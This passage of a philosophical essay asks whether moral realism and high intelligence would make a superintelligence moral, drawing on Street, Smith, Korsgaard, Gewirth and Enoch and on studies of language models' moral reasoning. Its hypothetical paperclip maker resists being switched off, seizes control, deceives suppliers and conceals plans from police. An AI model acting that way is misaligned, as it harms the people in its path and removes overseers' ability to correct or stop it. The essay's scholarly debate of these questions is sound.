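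Müller and Cannon also doubt that one sense of "intelligence" could serve for both premises. Humans, who have general intelligence, sometimes reconsider their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing, and a superintelligence should be able to ask the same about its own goal. An agent with only instrumental intelligence might never question its goal, but it might not be dangerous either. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but it is not a threat because it has no information about anything outside the board. To become a threat, a Go program would have to realise, for instance, that it cannot win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could realise this could not also realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

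Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Taking control of the world would help an agent to make paperclips, so an agent skilled enough at achieving its goals could take control. He agrees that a superintelligent Go program could consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking it, because it could consider anything that humans can. Whether it would conclude that keeping the promise is better depends on whether that is true, since a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe something false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" in the program's thinking means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise that has no effect on its games is not better, and the program is right not to think it is.

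A realist will object that "better" need not mean this. Häggström accepts that an objective sense of the word might affect his argument. He also admits that his defence is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal whatever the moral truth is.

The same ambiguity affects the knowledge premise. If superintelligence includes being better than humans at ethics as well as at chemistry and engineering, the premise is close to true by definition, provided that humans know any moral truths. But then skill at chemistry and engineering would not be enough to show that a machine is superintelligent. If intelligence is only the ability to achieve goals, the paperclip maker clearly has it, but the premise becomes the substantive claim that enough of this ability would lead an agent to moral truths.

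### How could an agent discover a moral truth?

The claim that high intelligence would bring moral knowledge is most plausible if moral facts are natural facts, as Boyd and Railton think. *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?* (Dogramaci 2021) quotes Boyd's theory of how words come to refer. Roughly, a word refers to a property if causes in the world tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. People used the word "water" for H2O long before they knew any chemistry, because H2O was what they drank and washed in. Perhaps "good" similarly refers to whatever has guided people's use of it, such as the meeting of human needs. If so, a machine could discover what goodness is by studying how people talk and what happens to them, and a superintelligence should be very good at this.

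Instrumental intelligence would be even more directly useful under what Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, calls Enlightened Self-Interest Realism. On this view, moral truths are truths about what agents must do to achieve their own ends. Oppression, for example, is wrong because in the long run it serves neither the oppressed nor their oppressors, who eventually face revolt. An agent skilled at finding means to ends would then be skilled at ethics, but what it ought to do would depend on its ends and on what others could do to it. A paperclip maker with nothing to fear from humans might correctly conclude that it had no duty to spare them. Because these truths depend on what agents want, the view is not realism in the stronger sense.

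If moral facts are not natural facts, no experiment will detect them. Philosophers who believe in such facts usually say that we know them by intuition. When we think about torturing someone for fun, for example, it simply seems wrong. Many combine intuitions by a method John Rawls named reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her general principles and her judgments about cases until they fit together. Suppose she believes the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness, but also judges that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to give his organs to five dying ones. When she notices the conflict, she revises the principle or the judgment and checks the result against further cases.

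The principle she ends up with depends on her initial moral judgments. If the killing had never struck her as wrong, she would have had no reason to amend her principle. A machine to which nothing seemed right or wrong would have no judgments to adjust, and one to which wasting steel seemed worse than murder might arrive at a coherent morality centred on steel. Greater intelligence would help such a machine notice conflicts among its judgments, but noticing a conflict does not settle which judgment to give up.

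Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, describes some of the choices that such reflection leaves open. People have to decide how much weight to give their first intuitions against a theory's simplicity, and how far they are willing to move from their current values. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, could disagree about which experiences are best.

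Moorhouse and MacAskill make these points assuming that there are no mind-independent moral truths. A realist thinks that each choice has a correct answer, but she faces the same choices, and reflective equilibrium does not identify the correct one. More time to think may even make people's moral views diverge. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres, but far apart after 100 miles.

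### Evidence that cannot decide between moral views

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this dependence on starting points exact. Consider two hypotheses:

H₁: it is wrong to cause severe pain to any animal for the sake of cheaper food.

H₂: it is wrong to cause such pain to human beings, but not to other animals.

Suppose for simplicity that one of them must be true. When an agent makes an observation E, the rule is:

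P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

P(H₁ | E) means the probability of H₁ given E. The first bracketed fraction is the agent's prior odds, or how much more probable it considered H₁ than H₂ before the observation. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the observation is if H₁ is true than if H₂ is.

Suppose the agent visits a slaughterhouse, hears the pigs scream and measures their stress hormones. It would expect the same observations whether or not it was wrong to hurt the pigs, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent's odds that hurting them is wrong do not change.

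A question of fact is different. Suppose machine A starts out 90 per cent confident that pigs feel pain, and machine B only 10 per cent. Each then makes ten independent observations that are twice as likely if pigs feel pain as if they don't. The observations multiply each machine's odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A's odds rise from 9:1 to 9,216:1 and B's from 1:9 to about 114:1, so both end up more than 99 per cent confident.

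Suppose that A is 90 per cent confident of H₁ and B is 10 per cent confident of it. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 1 multiplies their odds by 1, so even after a billion such observations A stays at 90 per cent and B at 10. A faster computer would not help, because it would get the same answer.

Facts still affect what the machines think about particular acts. Once A has learned that pigs feel pain, it will probably condemn slaughtering them. An intelligent agent that started with sound moral principles would apply them very well, but learning facts like this would not give it the principles.

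Häggström notes that it is unclear how to assign probabilities to metaethical claims, since standard decision theory deals with empirical claims. The same doubt may apply to H₁ and H₂. If it does, Bayes' theorem is a poor model of moral reasoning, but then the theorem also doesn't support the idea that more data would settle moral questions.

Naturalist realists may answer that moral facts affect what we observe. In Railton's example, disregarding people's interests leads to unrest. But someone who denies that disregarding them is wrong will expect just as much unrest, so the unrest does not show who is right. Naturalists also need something like Boyd's theory of meaning, which allows facts about how people use the word "wrong" to be evidence about what wrongness is.

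People's moral beliefs could be evidence in another way. Suppose machine B thinks that people have a slight ability to recognise moral truths, so that each person is 60 per cent likely to accept H₁ if it is true and 40 per cent likely if it is false. Each person who accepts H₁ then multiplies B's odds on H₁ by 1.5. If B asks ten people and all of them accept H₁, its odds increase by a factor of about 58, which raises its confidence from 10 to 86 per cent. But B would need reasons to believe that people have this ability and that the ten formed their opinions independently.

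### Is moral knowledge like mathematical knowledge?

Some facts can be learned by reasoning, without observation. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by presenting two smaller numbers that multiply to give it. He found them by calculation alone, and a computer would have found them sooner. Realists may say that machine B's low confidence in H₁ is also a mistake that it could correct just by thinking.

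Michael Huemer defends a view of this kind, in the tradition of the early twentieth-century philosophers G. E. Moore and W. D. Ross. According to Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Huemer thinks reason can give people moral knowledge, as it gives them mathematical knowledge, if they overcome their biases. Ross called the basic moral principles self-evident, meaning roughly that someone who understands them properly needs no proof, but he did not think they were obvious to everyone. A young child may not see that promises are binding, just as she may not see that an axiom of geometry is true. A superintelligence without human biases might therefore recognise more moral truths than we do.

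The comparison with mathematics supports the knowledge premise only if ethics has something like proof. Mathematicians who disagree about a result can check each other's steps. Hassan, following Mackie, points out that scientists also tend to agree about which data would settle a dispute, whereas people who disagree about morality often also disagree about the value of thought experiments, analogies and empathy. Without either making a mistake in logic, Machine A could hold that a pig's pain doesn't differ in any relevant way from the same pain in a human, and Machine B could hold that being human is the relevant difference.

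Even in mathematics, calculating from axioms cannot settle every question. If the usual axioms are consistent, they neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, so a computer could work from them forever without settling it. The dispute between A and B may be similar. A realist will say that reason can also recognise which basic principles are true. Perhaps it can, but this would be a further ability, and an agent might be superb at achieving its goals without it.

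### Street's argument from evolution

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street gives a reason to doubt that people can recognise moral truths of the kind realists believe in. Natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value. For example, ancestors who thought they had reason to protect their children left more descendants than those who didn't. If this influence had nothing to do with mind-independent moral truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched those truths.

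A realist could say instead that our ancestors survived because they grasped moral truths. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation. Parents who feel they must feed their children will have more surviving children whether or not it is true that they must, so the truth of the belief adds nothing to the explanation.

Street adds that creatures could have had an enormous range of values. They might have judged that infanticide is laudable, that plants matter more than human beings, or that something's being purple is a reason to scream at it. She later compared the realist's position to believing, without independent reason, that humans have won a lottery against long odds.

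Dogramaci replies that it may not be a matter of luck that our moral beliefs are mostly true. Street's imagined creatures have false moral views only if they disagree with us, and they disagree with us only if they have the same moral concepts. If they mean something different by "wrong", they don't contradict us, just as someone who says "the bank is muddy" about a river doesn't contradict someone who says "the bank is clean" about a building. Dogramaci draws on theories like Boyd's, on which a creature's concepts are, within limits, the ones that make its beliefs mostly true. On such theories, the history that gave us our moral beliefs would also have given us concepts that make most of them true.

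This may protect human moral knowledge, but it gives little support to the knowledge premise. By the same reasoning, a machine with its own history would have its own concepts. If the paperclip maker used "wrong" for whatever reduced its output, its beliefs about what was "wrong" might be mostly true, but they would not be beliefs about what we call wrong. It could learn our concept by studying us, as an anthropologist learns a foreign word, without using that concept to decide what to do.

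David Enoch's reply to Street has a similar limitation. He suggests that survival is good, at least to some extent. Natural selection led our ancestors to value things that helped them survive, so it led them to value some things that really are good. Even if this explains why human moral beliefs are fairly reliable, it doesn't explain why a machine's moral beliefs would be reliable if its training had rewarded only making paperclips.

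A machine without our evolutionary history would at least escape some of its effects. Humans favour their relatives and their own group, as natural selection would lead us to expect whether or not the favouritism is justified. An agent with no relatives might judge more fairly. But removing a bias helps only if the agent has some other way of knowing the truth. Removing a nearby magnet makes a compass more accurate because the needle also responds to the Earth's magnetic field. If Street is right, nothing in us responds to mind-independent moral truths, and we have no reason to expect a machine to do better.

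Training would also give the machine biases of its own. Engineers may reward it for completing tasks or for giving answers that people like, and neither guarantees true moral beliefs. If it learns from human writing, it may also pick up our intuitions, including any errors in them that came from evolution.

### Does growing agreement show that people are discovering moral truths?

If societies with very different starting points came to agree about morality, this might be a sign that they were discovering moral truths. Huemer argued in 2016 that this is happening. Over the centuries, and fastest in the last two, people in most of the world have turned against slavery, torture and conquest and have accepted democracy and votes for women. He thinks the change has been too quick for biological evolution to explain, and that a purely cultural explanation would require large coincidences. In his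 view, the simplest explanation is that the practices people have rejected really are wrong and people have come to see it.

Hassan answers that people can also come to agree for reasons unconnected with the truth. In the 1930s the psychologist Muzafer Sherif had people in a dark room describe the movement of a spot of light that was actually still. At first they saw very different movements, but their descriptions became more alike when they had to give them in front of a group. Political pressure can have the same effect. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which renounced polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the United States government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

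Huemer could reply that such pressures do not explain why so many societies have moved in the same direction. Arvan sets out an explanation of this wider trend that Nathan Cofnas offered in 2020. People at the bottom of a hierarchy resist abuse out of self-interest. As societies become richer and less violent, their members also find it easier to empathise with others. Both tendencies favour liberal values, whether or not there are any moral truths. Arvan thinks this explanation defeats Huemer's argument for non-natural moral truths but supports Enlightened Self-Interest Realism.

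Agreement is evidence for realism only if it is more likely if realism is true than if an alternative is. If Cofnas is right, liberal values would probably have spread whether or not realism is true, so their spread is little evidence for it. Hassan goes further, claiming that convergence alone cannot be evidence for realism because other explanations are possible. This is too strong, since those explanations may be very unlikely. But Cofnas's explanation is fairly plausible, and it also predicts that progress will be slower where the victims cannot resist.

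The treatment of farm animals seems to fit that prediction. Forethought points out that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills over 70 billion land animals a year. If this is a grave wrong, as many philosophers think, then moral insight has done much less for chickens than for groups that could organise and protest. But support for animal rights has also grown, so the evidence is mixed.

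Agreement among humans is weak evidence about machines, because humans share a biology and, increasingly, a culture, while the knowledge premise concerns minds that may share neither. Forethought suggests that readers who find moral realism confusing can instead ask whether aliens and AIs would reach the same ethical views as humans, or whether only beings with similar starting points would agree.

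### Do better reasoners reason better about ethics?

In a 2020 passage that Dung quotes, Peter Railton suggests there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to ethically relevant features of a situation. If so, engineers could not easily remove a system's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve other problems.

A nurse who cannot tell that a patient is frightened will make mistakes both about what he will do and about how to treat him. This example shows only that a good learner will notice the fear, which a skilled torturer also does. Railton needs the further claim that good learners come to treat the fear as a reason not to frighten people.

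He cites evidence from psychopaths, whose moral failings seem to go with cognitive deficits. Research on moral judgment gives this limited support, since it has found mostly small differences between psychopaths and other people.

A more general reason for optimism is that ethics involves reasoning, which a superintelligence would do better than we can. Forethought thinks it very likely that AI will eventually be better at ethical reasoning than any human. It quotes Bostrom, who compares the greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs because they can barely do philosophy. Much moral disagreement also depends on facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia, or on mistakes in reasoning that people would admit if shown them. A superintelligence would make few of these mistakes.

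How much this helps depends on how much moral error is of this sort. If nearly all of it is, intelligence would lead an agent that shared our basic values to most moral truths, assuming those values are sound. But the paperclip maker may not share them, and correcting its factual beliefs and its logic might leave it, like machine B, confident in a basic principle that the evidence does not bear on.

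### What tests of language models measure

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have become much more capable in a few years, and researchers have asked them many moral questions. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the models' moral competence. All but one asked for verdicts on cases, and 52 of the 69 compared the verdicts with a reference standard, such as the opinions of experts or of people recruited online. Only 10 assessed whether the verdicts were ones that sensible people could accept.

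Nearly all the papers also used cases in which someone had already picked out the important facts. If a researcher writes that a doctor lies to a dying patient to spare him distress, the model does not have to identify the lie among the other details of a day on the ward. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the remaining 1 per cent. They found only one paper in which models had to find the important facts in a raw stream of information.

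MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from the group Kilov and Lazar belong to, describes a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues. The models generally did better than non-experts on standard published cases. The researchers then wrote new cases that mixed the important facts with irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. Several models did significantly worse than the non-experts on these new cases.

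MoReBench, another study from 2025, scored models' moral reasoning on 1,000 scenarios against more than 23,000 expert-written criteria. The models averaged 77.5 per cent on criteria about avoiding harm but 41.5 per cent on criteria about logical reasoning. Models' performance in scientific and mathematical reasoning did not predict their performance in moral reasoning, and medium-sized models sometimes did better than larger ones. These results count somewhat against the idea that general ability brings moral ability.

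Ahmad and Takemoto studied 52 models and found that larger ones agreed more closely with human preferences in dilemmas about self-driving cars. This seems to support the opposite conclusion, but a model can agree with people's preferences without reasoning well. Developers have also released far more capable systems since these studies, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

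Different models also gave very different verdicts. MINT Lab reports a test on over 10,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Llama 2's verdict went against the person asking in 79 per cent of cases, while Claude Haiku's was in their favour in 87 per cent. Another study found that models trained in English tended towards individualist moral beliefs, while those trained in Chinese gave more weight to family and social harmony. If all these models were discovering the same truths, their views should depend less on their training data.

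Even perfect agreement with human verdicts would not show that a model knew any moral truths. A model trained on the newspapers of a slave-owning society might match the citizens' opinions exactly and be wrong about slavery every time. Where people disagree, researchers also have to decide whose answer to count as correct. Snoswell and colleagues think that, outside extreme cases, nobody can establish a moral ground truth to measure models against. They would rather test whether models are consistent, give good reasons for their verdicts and avoid unreasonable ones. Reasonable people are often mistaken, though, so a model could pass all these tests and still be wrong.

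No improvement in the tests would entirely remove this difficulty. Researchers can check a model's prediction about a chemical reaction by running the reaction, but to check whether its moral judgments are more accurate than their own, they have to rely on its arguments. If the model produced arguments that some common practice was gravely wrong, researchers could judge them only by their own moral intuitions, which might be mistaken.

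### Would people with superintelligent advisers find the truth and act on it?

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, come to hold accurate views about what is good and be significantly motivated to act on them. MacAskill calls this "pretty unlikely" in his summary of the essay, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*

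People might not want the truth from their advisers. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is mistaken. Someone may buy their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that, after endless ethical reflection, they would spend the money differently. Even good arguments may fail to persuade someone who lacks the background to follow them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare persuading such a person to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

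They mainly argue that convergence is doubtful whether or not realism is true. If realism is false, people with different starting points will probably end up with different values. If it is true, they expect the correct morality to strike most people as very weird, or even alien. If internalism is also true, people might refuse to learn this morality, because learning it would motivate them to act against their own interests. If externalism is true instead, people might learn it and not care.

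The claim that the true morality would seem alien is questionable. If we know moral truths by intuition, our intuitions should be a fair guide to them, and we would have little reason to believe a morality that conflicted with almost all our intuitions. But the point about internalism requires only that morality demand sacrifices. Some people already avoid hearing how much they should give to charity, perhaps because they suspect they would then feel obliged to give it.

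Internalism makes the knowledge premise harder to defend because people, as well as paperclip makers, may have reason to avoid moral judgments. A defender of the combined argument could reply that some moral truths are so obvious that any intelligent agent must see them. The defender would then have to explain why those truths would be obvious to an agent to whom nothing had ever seemed wrong.

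## Would a fully rational agent have to be moral?

Many people who expect a superintelligence to be moral have no theory of moral judgment. They think that an agent that ignored what it ought to do would be irrational, and that a superintelligence would not be irrational. Their argument replaces internalism with a claim about rationality:

1. There are moral truths about what a sufficiently intelligent agent ought to do, and these truths give it reasons to act.
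2. A fully rational agent is motivated, at least to some degree, by the reasons it recognises.
3. A sufficiently intelligent agent is fully rational and recognises at least some of its moral reasons.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent agent is motivated, at least to some degree, to do some of what it ought to do.

Patrick is not a counterexample to this argument. He can sincerely judge that he ought to help the stranger and feel no inclination to do it, provided that his indifference is irrational. The argument resembles conditional internalism in this respect, but it requires assuming much more about intelligence.

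If being rational includes responding to one's reasons, premise 2 is true almost by definition, and the argument depends mainly on premise 3. A superintelligence would certainly be rational in the instrumental sense, but premise 3 requires a richer kind of rationality, under which goals themselves can be irrational. Hume thought there was no such thing, and wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

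Informal versions of the argument sometimes use both senses. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, a short online post, argues that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, including moral ones, and that these beliefs constrain their final goals. A footnote supports the last step by claiming that an ideally rational agent that judges something wrong has a decisive reason not to adopt it as a goal, while an agent that is merely rational enough acquires some motivation against it, which other motives could outweigh. The post concludes that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. One commenter objected that a tendency can exist but be too weak to make an outcome likely.

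### Williams on reasons

Premise 1 is also open to dispute, because Williams's reasons internalism implies that a moral truth might not give every agent a reason to act. On his view, people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from their existing motives, could lead them to do it. They can therefore feel like doing something without having a reason to do it. In Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. He has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, because sound deliberation would correct his mistake. Deliberation can also involve imagination, as when someone pictures daily life in a job abroad and finds that she no longer wants the job.

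Williams also discussed a man who treats his wife badly and does not care. We can call the man selfish, cruel and brutal, but he might still be perfectly rational. Williams denied that the man has a reason to treat her better if nothing he cares about would lead him to do so, however well he deliberated.

Korsgaard pointed out in 1986 that Williams's condition does not show that rational people can be immoral. If sound deliberation would lead every agent to morality, whatever it cared about at the start, then every agent would meet the condition and have moral reasons. The dispute is therefore about whether sound deliberation would do this, and Smith, Korsgaard and Alan Gewirth have each tried to show that it would.

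### Smith on what rational agents would want

Smith's theory in *The Moral Problem* makes the existence of moral truths depend on what fully rational agents would want. On his analysis, an act is right in certain circumstances, roughly, if all fully rational agents would want it done in them. A fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly, which includes making its desires fit together. For instance, a woman who wants her own children, her nieces and the boy next door to be healthy may come to want all children to be healthy, because this general desire makes sense of the particular ones.

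If fully rational agents would end up with different desires, Smith's analysis implies that there are no moral truths. He was optimistic that their desires would converge. Moral argument has brought wide agreement about slavery and democracy, for example, and he thought some disagreements persist because people defer to an authority instead of reasoning.

On Smith's analysis, one cannot assume moral realism first and then work out how a superintelligence would behave. Suppose that a fully rational paperclip maker is possible. Its beliefs are all true and its desires are perfectly unified, but it wants promises kept only when this leads to more paperclips. Then not all fully rational agents would want promises kept, and the analysis implies that keeping them is not right. To establish that there are moral truths, one would first have to show that such an agent is impossible.

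David Sobel argued in 1999 that Smith had not given good enough reason to expect convergence. As with Huemer's argument, agreement among humans shows little about other agents, and agents who start with very different desires wouldn't obviously converge by making their desires coherent. The woman's concern for several particular children grew into a concern for all children. If the paperclip maker unified its desires for particular paperclips in the same way, it would come to want paperclips in general.

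Smith allows rational people to differ in some ways. If one man likes wine and another likes beer, they have reason to go to different bars, and Smith treats their tastes as part of their circumstances. Every rational agent could agree that someone who likes wine should go to the wine bar. But a liking for paperclips might also be part of an agent's circumstances, and then all rational agents would agree that a paperclip maker should make paperclips. To avoid this result, Smith needs a principled way to separate tastes, which rational agents may keep, from final goals that they would have to give up.

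Starting in 2013, Smith tried to derive convergence from the nature of agency. An ideal agent must be able to find out what the world is like and to satisfy its desires. These abilities can conflict, for example if the agent wants to believe a comforting falsehood. Smith argued that an ideal agent would therefore want not to interfere with its own capacity for knowledge, and that the same reasoning extends to its future self and to other agents. He concluded that every ideal agent would want to help other agents and not to interfere with them.

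The part about self-deception is plausible for a paperclip maker, which would lose track of its steel if it believed whatever was pleasant. Extending it to the deception of other agents is hard to defend. When the machine deceives a supplier, its own beliefs remain as accurate as before, so its abilities do not conflict.

### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

Korsgaard begins with the human capacity to reflect. A woman who wants another glass of wine can step back from the desire and ask whether to act on it, and she needs a reason to decide either way. Korsgaard thinks people find such reasons in the roles they identify with, which she calls practical identities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) gives the example of Guy, who values himself as a music teacher, an American citizen and Robert's best friend. If Robert is ill, being his friend gives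 Guy a reason to visit him.

Each of these roles gives Guy reasons only while he endorses it, and he could come to reject any of them. But if he rejected them all and put nothing in their place, he would have no reason to do anything. Korsgaard infers that he has a more basic identity, as a being who needs reasons in order to act. Following Kant, she calls the capacity that makes him such a being "humanity". She argues that Guy treats his ends as worth pursuing because he has rationally chosen them, and so he must value his own humanity. Since other people have the same capacity, he must value it in them too, or be incoherent. On this view, a Mafioso who kills his family's rivals fails as a rational agent, because no principle he could will for everyone would justify the killings.

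Korsgaard thinks moral questions have correct answers because there is a correct way to reason about what to do. She does not accept the stronger kind of realism, on which moral truths exist independently of all reasoning. If her argument is sound, every agent that values anything is committed to morality, so a defender of the argument from rationality does not need the stronger realism.

One objection is that a condition of value need not itself be valuable. Nobody could enjoy a concert in a hall without air, but a music lover need not value air for its own sake. Likewise, Guy could not value anything without the capacity to choose, but it doesn't follow that this capacity is valuable. Even if he values his own humanity for its own sake, he might value it as an egoist values his own happiness, without thinking that a stranger's humanity matters as much.

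Unlike Guy, a paperclip maker might treat paperclips as its goal without supposing that its choosing them makes them worth having. If valuing something requires reflecting on a desire and endorsing it, the machine may value nothing, in which case Korsgaard's argument doesn't apply to it.

### Gewirth's argument from action to rights

Gewirth, an American philosopher, tried to derive morality from the bare fact that someone acts for a purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* traces the argument to his book *Reason and Morality* (1978). Pomona College's *Gewirth’s Argument* (2021), a handout for an ethics course, sets out the part that leads to rights. With Gewirth's last steps added, and told from the agent's own point of view, the argument runs roughly as follows:

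1. I act for some purpose.
2. So I regard this purpose as good.
3. I can't act successfully without freedom and well-being, so I must regard my own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So I must have freedom and well-being.
5. So I have rights to freedom and well-being, and other people ought at least not to interfere with them.
6. What gives me these rights is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
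7. So all agents with purposes have the same rights.

Gewirth called the resulting principle the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires each agent to respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as her own. In a passage that Toddington quotes, Gewirth says that every agent makes the judgments about goodness and rights implicitly. He did not think that people consciously go through the steps of the argument.

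Critics have mostly attacked step 5. The Pomona handout supports it with a proof by contradiction. Suppose I deny that other people ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone. Then I accept that they may take these things away, and that I may end up without them. But by step 4, I must have them. So Gewirth held that an agent has to claim these rights "on pain of contradiction".

There is no contradiction if "must" in step 4 means only that I need these things to achieve my purposes. A chess player may need her queen to win, and do all she can to protect it, but still accept that the rules permit her opponent to take it. A paperclip maker could view people who want to switch it off in the same way. It would try to stop them, but need not think they were violating its rights or doing anything wrong.

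Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something is different from having a right to it. He thought rights depend on socially established rules, so claiming a right where no such rules existed would be like presenting a cheque in a society without money.

Gewirth's defenders have answered these objections at length. Beyleveld, in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality*, divides the argument into three stages. He gives three chapters to objections to the second stage, which contains step 5, and only one to objections to each of the others. In his version, the first stage shows that an agent must accept that she ought to defend the conditions of her agency from interference against her will. A paperclip maker could accept this, since it will make more paperclips if it defends its power supply. But that doesn't commit it to thinking that others ought not to attack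 it.

At step 6, a superintelligence might claim rights because it is so intelligent and deny them to humans. Gewirth's reply to such claims was that the agent would have to admit that it would lack these rights if it were less intelligent. Yet it would still need freedom and well-being in order to act, and its claim in step 5 was based entirely on that need. This reply is good if needing freedom and well-being establishes a right to them, but if step 5 fails, the superintelligence has no claim to rights that it would have to extend to anyone else.

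### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard and Gewirth both try to derive morality from what it is to be an agent. Philosophers call this approach constitutivism because it relies on aims or principles that supposedly help constitute agency. Enoch (2006) objected in *Agency, shmagency* that an agent could ask why it should care about being an agent.

Enoch imagined a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without whatever aim agents are supposed to have by their nature. If a philosopher tells the shmagent that it is not really an agent and does not act, it can reply that it is happy as it is. Similarly, trying to checkmate the opponent is arguably part of playing chess. Someone who moves the pieces only to make pretty patterns is not playing chess, but telling her so doesn't give her a reason to start.

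Korsgaard compares agents to houses. A house is meant to give shelter, and something that provides none is not a house. She thinks that people make themselves into agents by taking the means to their ends and by acting only on principles that could be laws for everyone. Someone who systematically failed to do this would eventually stop being an agent. Constitutivists often add that nobody can choose not to be an agent, because choosing is already an action.

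This reply is convincing for the principle about means and ends, because a machine that never took the means to its ends would achieve nothing, and nobody would need to worry about it. But suppose a machine builds factories, conceals its plans and outwits the police without ever asking whether its principles could be laws for everyone. That machine is an agent in any ordinary sense. If Korsgaard called it a shmagent instead, it would be just as capable and just as dangerous to the people in its way.

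Other philosophers think Enoch's objection is less powerful than it seems. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides misunderstand where agency's basic norm gets its authority. According to *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. These replies may show that the norms of agency have authority over agents, but those norms would still not move a machine that lacked the required aim.

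### A Caligula who makes no mistakes

Street thinks that morality cannot be derived from rationality alone. Her best-known example is an "ideally coherent Caligula", a version of the Roman emperor whose beliefs and values fit together perfectly. He values torturing people for fun above everything else. He understands how much his victims suffer, and he makes no mistakes in working out what follows from his values.

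According to *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a summary of one of Street's papers, Kantians deny that this Caligula could exist, because they think anyone who values torture must be incoherent somewhere. Street and others who follow Hume think he could exist and could have reason to torture people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* puts her view more starkly, saying that he might have no reason not to. Realists tend to agree that he could exist, but they think torture is still wrong and his values are mistaken.

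Realists who accept that Caligula is possible should be wary of the argument from rationality. On their view, he is mistaken about a moral truth, but not because of faulty logic or missing information, so better logic or more information would not necessarily correct him. If a coherent human could make this kind of mistake, so could a coherent superintelligence. Only the Kantian view would rule out both, and it depends on arguments like Korsgaard's and Gewirth's.

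Street tries to make her conclusion less repugnant. She argues that real people are very unlikely to be so coherent, since even cruel people usually have some sympathy or shame. She also suggests that if we imagined Caligula in full detail, we would find his values less baffling. And even if he had reason to torture people, we would have no reason to join in, and could condemn and stop him. These points are fair, but the first is less reassuring about a machine, which need not have the sympathy or shame that makes cruel humans inconsistent.

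Street also uses Caligula when she compares morality to a lottery. She argues that if moral truths are independent of what anyone values, we may be as bad at recognising them as he is. *Moral Lottery* (2011) replies that we give each ticket in a real lottery the same chance because we know how the draw works, and that we have no similar reason to treat every possible morality as equally likely to be true. So we may be entitled to our confidence that torture is wrong. But this reply is meant to justify our confidence, and does not explain how Caligula could reason his way to the truth from where he starts.

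Street thinks morality keeps its force even if it isn't rationally required. She compares it to love, which depends on chance but can still be compelling. The philosopher Michael Bratman objects that love's power to motivate people is different from authority over what they ought to do. Even if Street is right, the comparison gives no reason to expect a machine that has never cared about anyone to be moral.

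### Pain on future Tuesdays

The best case for thinking that final goals can be irrational comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a slightly painful one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt far more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is just a name on a calendar.

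Nearly everyone who hears this story thinks the man is irrational. If they are right, Hume was wrong, and a preference can be contrary to reason even when it does not depend on a factual mistake. Perhaps wanting paperclips above everything else is irrational in the same way.

Street defends the man by distinguishing two ways of filling in the story. In Parfit's version, he does care about his pain once Tuesday arrives. He is in conflict with himself, almost as if a different person took over his body every Tuesday. He arranges the operation on Monday and tries to escape it on Tuesday.

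In the other version, he remains indifferent throughout Tuesday. Street asks us to imagine that while the surgeon cuts, he notices the pain but is calm about it, as a Buddhist monk might be while walking on hot coals. He doesn't seem to suffer as other people would, so his choice of Tuesday looks less strange.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that this second man is not really indifferent to Tuesdays. His mood changes regularly, and he avoids pain on the days when it would make him suffer. A better test is to have him choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine will produce the whole experience and may make him believe on Tuesday that it is Wednesday, so his usual calm will not protect him. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he still seems irrational.

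This objection succeeds against Street's more sympathetic description of the man, but she can still say that a man who chose the intense suffering would be bizarre but not irrational. It is hard to see what argument could settle this, because the realist's main evidence is how irrational the choice seems.

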